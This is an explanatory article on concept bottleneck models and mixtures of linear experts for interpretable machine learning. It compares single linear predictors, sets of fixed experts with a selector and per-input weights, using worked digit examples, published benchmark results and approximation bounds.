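# Mixtures of linear experts over human-named concepts

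## Concepts, weighted sums and experts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that computes its answer in two steps. It first uses a raw input, such as a photograph, to predict a set of concepts, which are properties that people can name, like "has a curved bill". It then computes the answer from those concepts alone. The second step is often a weighted sum, in which every concept has a weight and the model adds up the weights of the concepts present. A person can then read the weights, or correct a wrong concept by hand and see how the answer changes.

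A mixture of linear experts keeps several such sums, the experts, and adds a selector that chooses one of them for each input. Mixtures of experts date from around 1990. CBMs in their present form date from 2020, and the literature on them has grown fast. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *What’s in the Bottle?*, 2 are from 2020 and 50 are from 2025. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* that most of the effort has gone into finding and predicting good concepts, and little into the step from the concepts to the answer. They propose a mixture for that step.

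### A bird classifier in two steps

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their name and their standard example, a bird classifier. The data are 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Models with the same structure already existed in 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the picture soon overtook them.

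The concept encoder, g, is an image-recognition network that the team retrained to output one value per attribute. The task predictor, f, is a single layer of weighted sums. To score a species, it multiplies each of the 112 concept values by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The model predicts the species with the highest score. The layer has 22,400 weights in all. For a photograph x, the whole model computes f(g(x)).

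The definition allows f to be nonlinear. The same team used a small three-layer network for f in a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

In the language of probability, with x for the input, c for the list of concept values and y for the answer, the model is

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) p(y | c)

The first factor on the right is the concept encoder and the second is the task predictor. The task predictor does not take the photograph x as input. Knab and colleagues state the assumption this requires, which is that the answer is independent of x given the concepts c. If the concept set is incomplete, information that the task needs is either lost at the bottleneck or bypasses it in a way that makes the concepts harder to trust.

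The attribute labels in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. Every training photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 values, and a task predictor trained on those values has at most 200 different inputs to tell apart. That is probably an easier test for a linear predictor than the number of photographs suggests. The knee data were not cleaned this way, and two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts.

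### Hard and soft concepts

The encoder produces a score for each concept, and a squashing function turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1. The model can pass the task predictor either the score or the probability (a soft concept), or it can round the probability to 0 or 1 first (a hard concept). Suppose "curved bill" has a weight of 3 for some species and the encoder gives it a probability of 0.6. Passing the probability adds 1.8 to that species' score, while rounding it to 1 first adds 3.

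Rounding concepts to 0 or 1 discards the encoder's uncertainty, so one concept on the wrong side of 0.5 shifts the score by its full weight. Soft values avoid this, but a network can learn to use the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 to encode something about the answer beyond the concept itself, which is one form of leakage. De Santis and colleagues round their yes-or-no concepts to avoid this.

Many models mix the two kinds. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for instance, one version of the task predictor trains on true values but receives probabilities when used.

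### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example must include x, c and y. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes that differ in what the task predictor receives during training.

In the independent regime the two parts have no contact until training is over. The encoder learns to predict the concepts from the photograph, and the task predictor learns to predict the species from the true concepts. In the sequential regime the encoder trains in the same way, and then the task predictor trains on what the finished encoder outputs, mistakes included. It can therefore adapt to concepts that the encoder often gets wrong. In the joint regime both parts train together and minimise one total:

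error of f(g(x)) on the answer y + λ × error of g(x) on the concepts c

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box whose middle layer has no particular meaning, and as λ grows, it approaches the sequential regime. The team chose λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for the knees. Their comparison model, in the last row below, has the same architecture but ignores the concepts.

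| Regime | What the task predictor trains on | Birds: species wrong | Birds: concepts wrong | Knees: root-mean-square error (grades 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | output of the finished encoder | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | output of an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | (none) | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

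On the knee data, the bottleneck does not hurt performance. On the bird data, it lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points in the independent and sequential regimes, whose difference is within the noise. Joint training recovers most of that loss because it can adjust the concepts towards whatever helps predict the answer. The average concept error does not reveal this distortion (joint training's 3.1% is the lowest in its column), so detecting it requires a different test.

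### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value and recomputes the answer. With a linear task predictor, the effect is simple enough to calculate by hand, because changing "curved bill" from 0 to 1 adds the concept's weight for each species to that species' score. This changes a value inside the model and does not imply that a bird with a different bill would belong to a different species.

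Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who supplies true concept values on request. For the knees, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours at once, because identifying the wing colour determines all of them. They had to correct several groups before accuracy rose much. These figures are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and the majority vote had already given all birds of a species the same concept values.

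The regimes rank differently on interventions. Independent models gain the most, which makes sense because their task predictors trained on true concepts, and an intervention supplies true concepts. The task predictors in the sequential and joint bird models receive raw scores, which have no true value to copy in, so the team set them to the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. When they connected a joint model to probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without interventions rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. In a joint knee model with λ set too low, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse, so the model's "bone spur" value did not quite represent bone spurs.

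Koh and colleagues also found a disadvantage of a linear predictor on the knee data. When they replaced the three-layer network with a single linear layer, accuracy before intervention hardly changed, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why.

A bottleneck can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant parts of an image. In another test, the team pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The network without concepts got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint CBM 48.2%, presumably because a concept like "black wings" occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds. A selector added to the model could still be influenced by the background, since it receives the whole image.

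### Experts and a selector

Dividing a task among several simple predictors is a much older idea than CBMs. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses the problem that a single network learns several subtasks slowly, because adjusting it for one subtask disturbs the others. The paper uses several small networks, the experts, and a gating network (here called the selector) that receives the input and assigns each expert a probability.

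Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. If d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its probability, that error is

‖d − Σᵢ pᵢ oᵢ‖²

Under this measure each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead imagined that the selector picks one expert at random, according to the probabilities, and they measured the average error of the pick:

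Σᵢ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Now every expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. (Their simulations used a refinement of this measure, in which an expert's share of the learning, called its responsibility, depends on how well it did on the case.) They wanted faster learning and had no interest in readability, but the change matters a great deal for it. Each expert can now be read alone as a complete rule, which isn't possible when an expert only corrects the others.

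They tested the idea on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two sound frequencies as input and experts that could each draw only one straight line between classes. Mixtures of 4 or 8 experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Ordinary networks of similar size were equally accurate but needed about twice as many passes through the data. In every run, only two or three experts stayed in use.

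Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, made the selector as simple as the experts and arranged both in a tree. Each expert is a weighted sum followed by at most one fixed non-linear function, and for numerical answers it is the plain sum. The selector also computes one weighted sum of the input per expert, vᵢ · x, and turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

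pᵢ = exp(vᵢ · x) / Σₖ exp(vₖ · x)

With two experts, this draws a straight border through the input space. On the border both experts count equally, and further away one of them dominates. The larger the difference between v₁ and v₂, the sharper the border, and with a very sharp border the model is close to two flat pieces with a crease between them. Jordan and Jacobs kept the pieces linear because dividing the data leaves less of it for each piece, which makes the estimates less stable. Simple pieces with soft borders limit this instability.

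In these early systems the selector typically received the same input as the experts. A mixture over concepts separates the two. In the linear model of De Santis and colleagues, which they call Lin-M-CBE, the experts receive only the concepts and the selector receives the raw input (in practice, features that a pretrained network has extracted from it):

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | c, m)

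Here m runs over the M experts, p(m | x) is the selector, and p(y | c, m) is expert m. When the answer is a number, expert m is a normal distribution centered on wₘ · c + βₘ, where wₘ contains the expert's weights and βₘ is its constant. When the answer is a class, each expert has one such sum per class, so two experts over the birds would start out with 44,800 weights. With M = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary CBM. In use, the model draws one expert according to p(m | x) and computes the answer with that expert alone. Readers can inspect the experts, but the selector is a neural network, and De Santis and colleagues list its opacity as a limitation of their method.

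### Two examples with digits

There are two different reasons why one weighted sum would not be enough, and a small example illustrates each. Both examples are simplified from a test in the same paper, for which De Santis and colleagues generated 100,000 images, each with two handwritten digits and an arithmetic sign between them. The concepts are the two digits, and the answer is the result of the calculation. The sign is in the image but is not one of the concepts.

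Suppose that the digits a and b are independent, that each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, and that the encoder always gets them right. All errors below are average distances from the correct answer.

In the hidden-sign example, the sign is plus or minus with equal chance, so y is a + b or a − b. If a = 5 and b = 3, the answer is 8 or 2, and the concepts give no information about which. A guess of 5 is wrong by 3 in both cases. A guess of 8 is right half the time and wrong by 6 the other half, so its average error is also 3. No guess has an expected error below b. The rule y = a achieves this minimum for every pair of digits, and its average error is 4.5, the average value of b.

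That rule is already linear. A neural network of any size that is given only a and b can do no better than 4.5, because the sign can't be computed from the digits. Two linear experts, y = a + b and y = a − b, have no error if the selector reads the sign from the picture. If the selector also had only the digits, it would have to choose at random. Half of the answers would be right and half would be off by 2b, so the average error would again be 4.5. The entire gain therefore comes from the selector's use of the picture. In the real test, with four signs and four experts, one of the trained experts was 1.08a + 1.01b − 0.22, which is recognisably addition.

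In the product example the sign is always a multiplication sign, so y = a × b. The concepts now determine the answer completely. The best single linear fit is

y = 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25

and it is the best whether one minimises squared or absolute errors. It misses the true product by (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5). A digit lies 2.5 away from 4.5 on average, so the mean error is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. At the corners it is much worse: for 9 × 9 the fit gives 60.75, and for 0 × 0 it gives −20.25. Interventions are no help, because both digits are correct to begin with. A non-linear predictor that can multiply has no error.

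Linear experts can also compute the product, but it takes more of them. Once a is fixed, a × b is linear in b, so ten experts, one for each value of a (y = 0, y = b, y = 2b and so on up to y = 9b), reproduce it exactly. Two experts, one for a up to 4 and one for a from 5 up, reduce the error from 6.25 to 3. The selector needs only a from the picture, which is already a concept.

A single sum fails in the hidden-sign example because a concept is missing, and in the product example because the relation is not linear. These problems need different remedies, but real tasks can have both. For example, if the sign is added to the hidden-sign example as a third concept s, equal to 1 or −1, the answer can then be written as a + s × b, which contains a product. The best single linear fit is a + 4.5s, with an error of 2.5. Adding the concept reduces the error, but removing the rest requires a non-linear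 predictor or two linear experts selected by s.

### One function, several, or another kind

There are four main views on how to get from concepts to an answer. De Santis and colleagues place most of the models involved on a plane whose axes are the number of functions and the type of function.

The oldest view uses one linear function for all inputs, as in the bird classifier. Its defenders can argue that a linear predictor performs well when the concepts are good enough, and that improving the concept set is the way to raise accuracy. The product example is a problem for this view unless someone adds the product itself as a concept.

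Lin-M-CBE is based on a fixed set of linear functions with a selector. A person can still read every sum before anyone uses the model, but cannot as easily tell when each sum applies.

Other models produce a new linear function for each input. LICEM, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, uses a network to generate the weights. This handles both the hidden sign and the product (for 7 × 3, the weights could be 3 for a and 0 for b), but there is no finite list of sums to check.

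The remaining view replaces the weighted sum with another kind of formula: logical rules over the concepts, expressions that a search program assembles from operations such as multiplication and sine, or a small neural network like the one for the knees. A formula of this kind can express the product example in full as a × b. On the hidden sign, it can do no better than 4.5 using only a and b, the same as every other approach.

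## The case for a single linear function

Most CBMs apply one table of weights to every input, with a row for each concept and a column for each class. A reviewer can read the whole table before anyone uses the model, and correcting a weight that makes no sense changes the rule for every future input. Unlike a mixture of experts, a single table has no opaque selector to explain, and each weight is learned from the whole training set instead of one expert's share of it.

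Defenders of the single table therefore try better concepts and better training before adding predictors.

### Making the table small enough to read

The bird classifier has 22,400 weights, and few people would check them all. Sparse training sets most of them to exactly zero. The best-known example is the label-free CBM of Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, which needs no human concept labels. The language model GPT-3 proposes concepts from the class names, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, supplies the values that the concept encoder learns to reproduce. Once the encoder is finished, training looks for the weights W and constants b that minimise

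Σᵢ error(W cᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ [ α Σ |w| + ((1 − α) / 2) Σ w² ]

Here cᵢ is the list of concept scores for training picture i and yᵢ is its class. The bracket is the elastic-net penalty, summed over every weight w in the table. The absolute-value term penalizes each unit of weight equally, however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it reduces the error by more than λα per unit. The squared term adds almost no penalty near zero, so it shrinks large weights without removing small ones. It also tends to spread weight among concepts that occur together. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty acts almost entirely to set weights to zero.

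The usual solver, GLM-SAGA, comes from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021). *Take 5* (2023) describes the solver as computing a series of tables, each less sparse than the one before, and clipping tiny weights to zero along the way. It is designed for concept scores with a mean of zero and equal spread, because a concept with a narrow range would otherwise need a larger weight and incur a larger penalty. With this scaling, an absent concept usually has a negative score instead of zero, so its absence also affects the answer.

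The researcher then picks a table of the desired size. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, between 0.7% and 15% of the total. At 30 per class, a table for 200 bird species would have 6,000 non-zero weights. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) criticises such thresholds as ad hoc, since someone has to set them anew for each application. *Show and Tell* (2025) still uses the same penalty and solver, with a concept layer that also records where in the image a concept appears.

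Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, made the average number of non-zero weights per class a standard measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), so that researchers can compare models of equal size. Without a limit on NEC, researchers can learn little about the concepts from accuracy. The same team showed that a dense linear layer on top of an untrained, random concept layer can match the black box once there are about as many concepts as features.

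### Better concepts

Concepts guessed from class names can be poor ones. For a set of skin-lesion photographs, language models proposed "warm to the touch", which no camera can record, and "medical report", which appears in none of the pictures. Antonio De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from the black box instead. (Francesco De Santis, who led the work on Lin-M-CBE, is a different researcher.)

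Their Mechanistic CBM starts from a trained image classifier. It takes candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the classifier's features as a combination of a few active units. GPT-4.1 names each unit based on 10 pictures that activate it and 10 that don't, then labels up to 1,000 pictures by whether they show that concept. A new concept encoder trains on these labels, and a sparse linear layer with the same elastic net maps the concepts to classes. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

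The team measures size per decision instead of per class. For each picture and class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, take the absolute values, and count how many of the largest products make up 95% of the total. The average of these counts is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). They prefer it to NEC because an NEC of 5 with three classes limits the whole model to 15 concepts. A pineapple can appear peeled or growing in a field, so the class needs concepts for both, even though a single photograph may show only one.

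| Accuracy at an NCC of 5 | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

Better concepts reduced the gap to the black box from 14–19 points to 3–7, with the same kind of linear layer on top. Errors in such a model are also easy to trace. In one skin-lesion picture, the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" led to a wrong diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

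When the team replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy was lower at an NCC of 3 to 5 but about the same from about 10 upwards. High accuracy in a large table is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, come even closer to a black box's accuracy. They also extract concepts with a sparse autoencoder, have a language model remove those that are hard to see or irrelevant to the task, and keep a set from which they can rebuild CLIP's internal description of a picture. They then represent each picture as a sum of a few concepts and discard whatever the concepts can't rebuild. Over 11 datasets their model averages 86.97%, against 87.38% for a linear layer trained directly on CLIP's features. The concept scores are sparse but the table of weights is not, which makes the table harder to check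 in advance.

In all these comparisons, the black box ends in a linear layer over its features, so a linear layer over concepts that reproduce those features should perform almost as well. The results are good evidence that concepts can replace features on photographs, but they hardly test whether one linear function is enough when the concepts combine nonlinearly.

### An opaque teacher

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single linear layer but changes how it and the concept encoder are trained. It does so because many recent models can be accurate whatever their concepts are. In a label-free CBM, the concept encoder is a linear map, W₁, applied to the features f(x) of a pretrained network. The final linear layer, W₂, then gives the class scores W₂W₁f(x), and W₂W₁ is a single linear map. With enough concepts, W₂ can undo W₁, so the model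 can be as accurate as a linear probe (a linear layer trained directly on the features). On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear CBMs were more than 85% accurate with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. A strict limit on the size of W₂ weakens this argument, since undoing W₁ generally takes many weights per class.

The proposed remedy is a two-layer concept encoder, made non-linear by setting negative values to zero between the layers. The encoder learns to reproduce the concept scores of a vision-language model such as CLIP, while the map from concepts to classes stays linear. With this encoder, replacing the concepts with random strings lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. Accuracy is still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so the meaningless concepts still carry a good deal of information.

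The team also proposes a check on the concept set before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest concept scores, turn them into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With the vision-language model SAIL, the entropy is 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts for ImageNet100, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. The results depend heavily on the vision-language model. With CLIP, Roman law concepts do slightly better than the real bird attributes on the bird photographs (4.42 against 4.46).

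The non-linear encoder costs accuracy, and the team tries to win it back with distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. The teacher is a linear probe, which doesn't use concepts. With the concept scores fixed, the final layer minimises

error on the true classes + elastic-net penalty + β × distance from the teacher's predictions

where β is between 0.5 and 2 depending on the dataset. Before comparing the two sets of predictions, the method flattens the probabilities, so that the final layer also learns which wrong classes the teacher considers plausible.

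| Accuracy | Without teacher | With teacher | The teacher itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 (365 types of scene) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distillation closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365. It also doesn't fully make up for the accuracy lost by using the non-linear encoder, since a linear encoder with no teacher reaches 87.96% on ImageNet100. The concept scores are fixed before distillation, so the teacher can't add information to them, but it can steer the weights towards patterns in the scores that have little to do with the concepts' names. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need further checks for leakage.

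Better concept supervision improved accuracy more than the teacher did. Taking the target scores from the vision-language model SigLIP instead of SAIL raised the distilled model's ImageNet100 accuracy from 85.56% to 90.12%. With the strongest image network tested, the CBM reached 96.14% and the linear probe 96.56%. The random-string test was run only with SAIL, so some of this gain could come from leakage.

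The full method, with the best combination of networks for each dataset, is 86.73% accurate on the birds, 92.50% on CIFAR100 (small pictures in 100 classes), 54.64% on Places365 and 81.56% on all of ImageNet. The label-free CBM's published accuracies are 10 to 27 points lower, but it used older image networks, so the difference can't all be due to the training method.

### Selecting concepts for each picture

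A decision compares all the classes, so the weights for one class don't fully explain it. On ImageNet, each of the 1,000 classes uses its own 30 or so concepts, and together the classes use nearly the whole set. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted the concepts that affect at least one class score for a given picture. In a label-free CBM the average was 4,238, or 94% of the concepts. For one photograph of a dog, the five concepts that contributed most included "police officer", "security system" and the absence of "wealthy person".

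Their alternative, the unsupervised CBM, discovers its concepts by breaking down a pretrained network's features into recurring directions. A concept's score measures how closely a picture's features align with its direction. The model then computes

class scores = W · TopK(s − o) + b

where s is the list of concept scores, o is a learned offset for each concept, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. W is one sparse table, which again trains with the elastic net. Two versions with learned thresholds instead of a fixed k performed about as well.

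On ImageNet this model uses 42 concepts per picture and is 79.3% accurate. Without selection, the same model uses all 3,000 concepts and reaches 79.8%, so selection lowers accuracy by about half a point. The label-free CBM reaches 78.1% and the black box 80.9%. Selection helps less on the birds, where about a third of the concepts stay active. Participants in a user study strongly preferred the model's explanations to those of a label-free CBM. But the discovered concepts come as sample image patches without names, and when the team had GPT-4o name them, many of the descriptions were poor and needed correction by hand.

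The team also demonstrated the main practical advantage of a single table, which is that it lets researchers check a repair for one picture against all the others at once. The model had mistaken a tench for an eel, and GPT-4o suggested raising one concept's weight for "tench". After the team scaled down the change, the model classified the picture correctly, and test accuracy rose from 79.322% to 79.328%, or three pictures in 50,000.

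A model that selects concepts for each picture is not strictly a single linear function, because it can sum different concepts for different pictures. But all the weights come from one table that a person can inspect in advance, and the rule for choosing concepts uses only the concept scores. Each concept has one weight per class, which selection can switch off but can't change. In a mixture, the same concept can count for a class in one expert and against it in another.

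### When one concept needs two weights

Francesco De Santis and colleagues object that a single function often fails to capture how the answer depends on the concepts. One of their tests uses arithmetic word problems. The concepts are the three numbers in the text. The answer follows one of four formulas, such as N₀ × (N₁ + N₂) or N₀ × (N₁ − N₂), depending on the wording, so a single function has to average over them.

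In the hidden-sign example, the second digit, b, should have a weight of 1 when the sign is plus and −1 when it is minus, but the best single linear function, y = a, gives it a weight of 0. Sparse training would drop b from the table, and a reader would conclude that it is irrelevant, even though it affects almost every answer.

A single linear function can handle variety within a class. For example, it can recognise both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field by giving positive weights to the concepts for each. It falls short when the same concept has to count differently from one case to another.

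Including the sign as a third concept lowers the single table's average error only to 2.5. A defender of the table can argue for including it because the sign is visible in the picture, but a sum can only add or subtract a fixed amount for a minus sign, and the right amount depends on b.

The reply does work with more specific concepts. Suppose the model has "number to add", p, and "number to subtract", q, in place of b. For 5 + 3, p is 3 and q is 0, and for 5 − 3 it is the other way round. Then

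y = a + p − q

is exact, with one linear function and no selector. Nobody has to label p and q by hand, since the model can compute them from b and the sign, although that calculation is a non-linear step before the sum.

The same construction works for any number of known cases. Each case gets its own copy of every concept, which is zero in all other cases, and one additional concept that marks the case. A single weighted sum over these concepts can do whatever one linear expert per case could do, but it needs as many weights as all those experts together. Because the case is now a concept, a person can see that the model classified a sign as a minus and can correct it if the sign was really a plus, which is not possible with an opaque selector.

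A mixture of linear experts requires someone to know the cases in advance, or a discovery method to find them. The cases are obvious in arithmetic, but nobody has a list of them for the 200 bird species. Even two cases would double the size of the table there, and the concepts that mark the cases would add to it.

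## The case for a fixed set of linear experts

A mixture doesn't require anyone to list the cases in advance. Training sorts the inputs into groups and fits a weighted sum to each, and the user only chooses the number of experts, M. De Santis and colleagues give two reasons for using more than one expert: different inputs may follow different rules, as in the hidden-sign example, and several sums can replace one rule that is too complex for a single sum, as in the product example.

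Engineers mostly use mixtures of experts to save computation, because each input passes through only part of a large network. Here the aim is to reduce how much people have to read. A person can understand one answer by reading a single linear formula, although someone who has to approve the model must read all M formulas. This works only if each expert always stands for the same formula, so De Santis and colleagues attach exactly one formula to each of the selector's choices. Increasing M makes the model more flexible but adds to the formulas that must be read before approving it.

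A finite list can still be very long, and for the bird species, a reviewer would need sparse training even more with two experts than with a single table.

### Advantages over a new function for each input

LICEM and similar models generate new weights for every input. De Santis and colleagues claim that using a fixed set of experts instead makes the model more robust and lets people check the formulas for consistency, verify them before use and insert known ones.

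The consistency problem arises because a network that can use a new formula for every picture can get the right answer from the wrong formula. For 5 + 3, a + b, 1.6a and the constant 8 all give 8, so they can't be told apart by the answer alone. A fixed expert has to use the same two weights and the same constant for every picture it receives, so three additions with suitable digits are enough to rule out everything except a + b. A person can also compare the experts and judge whether they make sense as a set.

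Being able to check the model before using it is the most practical of the four. For one seabird, the crested auklet, the weight LICEM gave to "brown underparts" varied continuously around zero from picture to picture. In a mixture with two experts, the weight had only two possible values, so an ornithologist could judge both without seeing any pictures.

A person can also add a known formula to the set and freeze it. When the team supplied all the true formulas in one version of the model, the average error on the arithmetic word problems was 1.00, compared with 2.63 for learned linear experts. Those formulas contain products, so the result supports inserting the right formula rather than using linear experts in particular. But an expert could also hold a known linear rule, such as a medical score that adds up points for symptoms, whereas a network that generates new weights for each input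 has no fixed expert to hold such a rule.

To test robustness to unfamiliar inputs, De Santis and colleagues mixed every input half and half with random noise on four tasks with numerical answers, then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. LICEM's average error rose from below 2 on clean inputs to about 100 on noisy ones before the corrections, and the model recovered poorly even when every concept was correct. The researchers attribute this to leakage, in which the noisy input still affects the answer through the weights. In a mixture with corrected concepts, noise can only make the selector pick the wrong expert, so with the digits 5 and 3, the hidden-sign model would still answer either 8 or 2.

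This test favored the mixtures, because the team set the number of experts to the true number of rules, which people rarely know. LICEM also represents each concept with 16 numbers instead of one, so the two kinds of model differ in more than the number of functions.

### How many experts a curved function takes

De Santis and colleagues also prove that enough linear experts can approximate any continuous function of the concepts to any desired accuracy. The proof follows from a classic result about piecewise linear functions and assumes that the selector sends every input to the right piece.

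A second proposition limits the error for a given M. Suppose there are n concepts, each ranging over an interval of length L, and the function is smooth. Then some choice of M linear experts satisfies

largest error ≤ C × L² × D / M^(2/n)

Here C is a constant and D measures how strongly the function curves. If the function is linear, D is zero and one expert is enough.

The exponent comes from counting boxes. We divide the range of each of the n concepts, of length L, into parts of width h, and give each resulting box its own expert. Within a box, the best linear function differs from a curved one by at most a constant times h², so halving h reduces this bound to a quarter. But halving h also splits every box into 2ⁿ smaller ones. This takes M = (L/h)ⁿ experts in total, so h is L / M^(1/n), and squaring it gives the formula.

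Halving the bound therefore requires 2^(n/2) times as many experts. For two concepts, that means twice as many. This is close to the result in the product example, where adding a second expert reduced the average error from 6.25 to 3. The factor grows exponentially with n.

Mendes and Jiang (2011), in *Convergence Rates for Mixture-of-Experts*, extended an earlier result that gives the same rate for ordinary mixtures. Their measure behaves like a squared error, so their exponent for linear experts is 4/n. They also asked whether it is better to combine many simple experts or a few complex ones. Letting experts use squares and products of concepts improves the exponent in the bound above from 2/n to 3/n if the function is smooth enough, but each expert then has many more numbers to read.

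| Concepts | Linear: experts needed to halve the bound | Linear: numbers per expert | Quadratic: experts needed to halve the bound | Quadratic: numbers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as many | 3 | 1.6 times as many | 6 |
| 10 | 32 times | 11 | 10 times | 66 |
| 112 | about 7 × 10¹⁶ times | 113 | about 2 × 10¹¹ times | 6,441 |

More experts also require more data. In the analysis by Mendes and Jiang, the total error has a second part that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of training examples, N. For linear experts, the two parts are best balanced when M grows in proportion to N^(n/(n+4)). The squared error then falls in proportion to N^(−4/(n+4)), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the squared error by about 80% with two inputs, but by only 8% with 112.

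These figures would rule out a mixture over 112 concepts only if every task were a worst case. An upper bound guarantees that a certain number of experts is enough, but fewer may do just as well. Mendes and Jiang note that the rate is sharp, meaning that no better exponent holds for all functions of the same smoothness. Some functions do need that many experts, but only if they curve in a great many directions at once. If a function curves in only one of 112 concepts, dividing that concept's range is enough, and halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many experts. The hidden-sign example needs two experts however many other concepts the model has, as long as those concepts enter each rule linearly.

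The bound also fits classification poorly. The bird concepts are yes-or-no, and after the majority vote the training data contains at most 200 different combinations of them. A classifier only has to give the right species the highest score, so it doesn't need to match any particular function closely.

Such theorems also call for caution because they can hold even when the experts have no weights worth reading. Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan (2016), in *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models*, prove that mixtures which blend their experts' outputs can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, smooth or not. Their proof needs only experts that output a constant, so only the selector responds to the input. The sum or product of two such blends is again a blend of constants, with more experts. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family of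 functions with these properties (and a few simpler ones) comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

The same thing could happen in a model that picks one expert at a time. When the task is to add two digits in a picture, 19 experts that output the constants 0 to 18 would make no errors if the selector could recognise the sum from the picture. So neither a theorem of this kind nor high accuracy is evidence that the experts describe the task. A small M makes this less likely, because a few constants can't cover many different answers.

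### Linear experts on measured features

Researchers tested mixtures of readable experts on tabular data before anyone built one from linear functions of concepts. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) used 15 tabular and time-series datasets. Its experts are linear models or small decision trees, and its selector is either a linear model or a neural network. The experts and selector both receive raw features, such as the number of customers in a shop. For data with a time order, the selector also receives the experts' most recent errors.

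Training started from the error measure of Jacobs and colleagues, which trains each expert to produce a whole answer. The team added penalties for leaving experts unused, for experts giving similar outputs, and for switching experts abruptly from one time step to the next. They then froze the experts and trained only the selector.

One of the tasks was to predict the sales of Rossmann stores from 30 features. The table gives the root-mean-square error.

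| Model | Linear models | Small decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all inputs | 1,499 | 1,181 |
| 20 experts, linear selector | 1,299 | 821 |
| 20 experts, neural selector | 671 | 548 |

An ordinary neural network had an error of 458. Twenty linear experts with a linear selector closed about a fifth of the gap in error between a single linear model and that network, and with a neural selector they closed about four fifths. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the neural selector, which people can't interpret.

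The same task shows how loose the worst-case bound can be. With 30 features, halving the bound takes about 33,000 times as many experts. But 20 linear experts with a neural selector halved the error of a single linear model (from 1,499 to 745), even when the selector didn't receive past errors. This comparison is rough because the bound is for the largest error and these figures are for a kind of average. Accuracy improved as the number of linear experts increased to about 40, then declined slightly because some experts received too little data.

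In other tasks an interpretable selector was good enough. For FICO credit scores, a single regression model had an error of 4.34, a mixture with an interpretable selector 3.37 and a neural network 3.32. For the time series, 10 linear experts did about equally well with a linear selector and a neural one, and they were often more accurate than the neural networks they were compared with. But a single linear model also beat those networks on several series, so the networks weren't a very strong baseline there.

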